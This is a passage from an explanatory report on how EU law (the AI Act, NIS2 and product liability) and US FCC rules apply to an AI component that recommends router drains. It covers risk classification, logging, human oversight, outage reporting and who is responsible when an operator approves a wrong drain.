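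The stronger reading is that a component that recommends or performs drains in the example data centre isn't high-risk. It keeps traffic moving, and a wrong drain slows applications without damaging equipment or injuring anyone. The Commission treats loss of service separately from physical harm, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the whole infrastructure category as narrow.

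A different purpose could make the component high-risk even if its action stayed the same. Suppose it also watches for overheating circuit boards and proposes cutting router B's power before a fire starts. That resembles the draft's example of AI that triggers a safe stop in a dangerous condition, so the component would probably be high-risk even if an operator had to approve every power cut. The company couldn't avoid this classification by dividing the work among several agents, because the Commission would assess together all agents that serve the same high-risk purpose.

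Emergency calls are the hardest case. If a wrong drain disconnects a mobile mast, someone nearby may be unable to call an ambulance. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a system can become a safety component because of the consequences of its failure, even if nobody intended it for safety. The Omnibus exception supports this reading, as does one of the Commission's road examples, which lists obstructed ambulances among the dangers of a faulty traffic-control system.

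However, the draft requires direct protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity, which a traffic optimiser doesn't provide. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because its link to any harm is indirect, even though its errors could disrupt the supply. The same reasoning would exclude most drains. But the draft dates from May 2026, two months before the new definition, and the final version may treat consequences differently. According to Secure Privacy, a company that publishes compliance advice, the Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The guidelines won't be binding, but market regulators will use them as a starting point.

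Some forms of support could be exempt even if they are safety components. A tool that flags errors in an operator's finished plan may qualify as improving completed human work, but a tool that replaces the plan with a substantially different one wouldn't. There is also an exemption for a "narrow procedural task", but producing a ranked list is unlikely to qualify because ranking involves judgement. A supplier that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before it sells the system, and must also register the system.

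A company should therefore record how it classifies each use and why, and review that record when it adds a new action or extends the component to links that carry emergency calls.

### Logs, oversight and use under the Act

If the component is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the component and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A network company that builds its own component is both provider and deployer.

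Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. The article specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. A network system could therefore comply with much less detailed logs than the record for rack 7.

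Article 14 (2024) requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a modest standard because an operator can know about the bias and still approve the wrong drain. A provider could put a warning on the screen and claim to have met this requirement, so the company would still need to measure its operators' catch rate. The article also requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, so a second reviewer for router drains remains the company's own choice.

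*Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator arguably lacks that support if they get 40 requests an hour, or that authority if they need a manager's permission to reject one. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell employees before using such a system at work.

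Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the component is high-risk. These measures must take into account the staff's training and the system they use, but the law doesn't require a guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Reporting outages, whatever caused them

A wrong drain that causes a serious outage can trigger reporting duties that apply whether or not AI was involved. The main EU law is NIS2, the 2022 directive on cybersecurity. Its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, so it covers outages caused by mistaken configuration changes as well as attacks. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others.

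Telephone networks in the United States are a useful comparison, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long used a numerical threshold for them:

| | NIS2 | FCC rules for telephone networks |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | At least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, with separate triggers for emergency calls |
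| First notice | Within 24 hours | Within two hours for traditional and mobile networks |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | A month after the 72-hour report | Within 30 days |

User-minutes are the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes, so 30,000 people without service for half an hour reach the threshold. Software can easily check this, and the controller could alert the company's reporting team automatically. NIS2's general test needs more judgement, although the EU has set numerical thresholds for some services. For example, a cloud service has a significant incident if it is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. For telecom companies, the details depend on national law.

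The first notice under NIS2 is due long before anyone can be sure of the cause. A company with good decision records can at least establish within the day whether the AI component changed anything before the outage, who approved the change and which devices it affected. The final report has to include the likely root cause, and "operator error" would be a poor explanation if the record shows that the operator's screen left out the decisive reading.

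The EU's 2018 communications code also requires countries to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. This applies whether an operator carries out a drain by hand, an operator approves it or the controller starts it automatically. The company should therefore have the controller check the effect on emergency calls before every drain, including those an operator has approved.

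### Responsibility for an approved mistake

Suppose the component wrongly recommends draining router B, an operator approves, and customers lose service. Regulators will normally turn to the network company, because it has the reporting and security duties. NIS2 also makes senior management responsible for approving and supervising security measures. Customers will usually claim from the company too, since their contract is with it, and employers are generally liable for employees' mistakes at work. The details vary by country, but an operator's approval seldom transfers the company's legal duties to the operator.

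The company may then try to recover its loss from the supplier, and whether it can will depend largely on the contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require the injured person to prove negligence. But they cover only injury and certain damage to private property and data, so they would not cover the company's refunds or its business customers' lost sales after a wrong router drain. A company that buys a decision-support component should therefore negotiate who pays for wrong recommendations, and require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and keep its own records.

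The company can also accidentally become a provider under the AI Act if it turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk safety component. The original supplier must then give the company technical documentation, information on known ways the system fails, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. In that case, the company would have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

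Legal liability doesn't settle who was at fault inside the company or at the supplier. The decision record is more useful for that:

| What the record shows | Who could best have prevented the mistake |
|---|---|
| The component had the errors on port 8, but the screen left them out | Whoever designed the screen |
| The supplier knew that the model confused boards with links and didn't report it | The supplier |
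| The operator had 12 requests waiting and 40 seconds for each | The managers who set the workload |
| The controller ran a different command from the one on the screen | Whoever built or configured the controller |
| The operator had time, saw the conflicting evidence and approved without testing it | The operator, in part |

Even in the last case, the operator is only partly responsible, because the company chose a process that depends on people noticing rare mistakes. Once planted tests have shown how many mistakes operators miss, the company can accept that risk, add a second check or stop showing recommendations of that kind, but it can't reasonably treat each miss as an individual failing. It can reasonably treat it as an individual failing when an operator deliberately bypasses a check, or keeps approving requests without opening them after repeated warnings.
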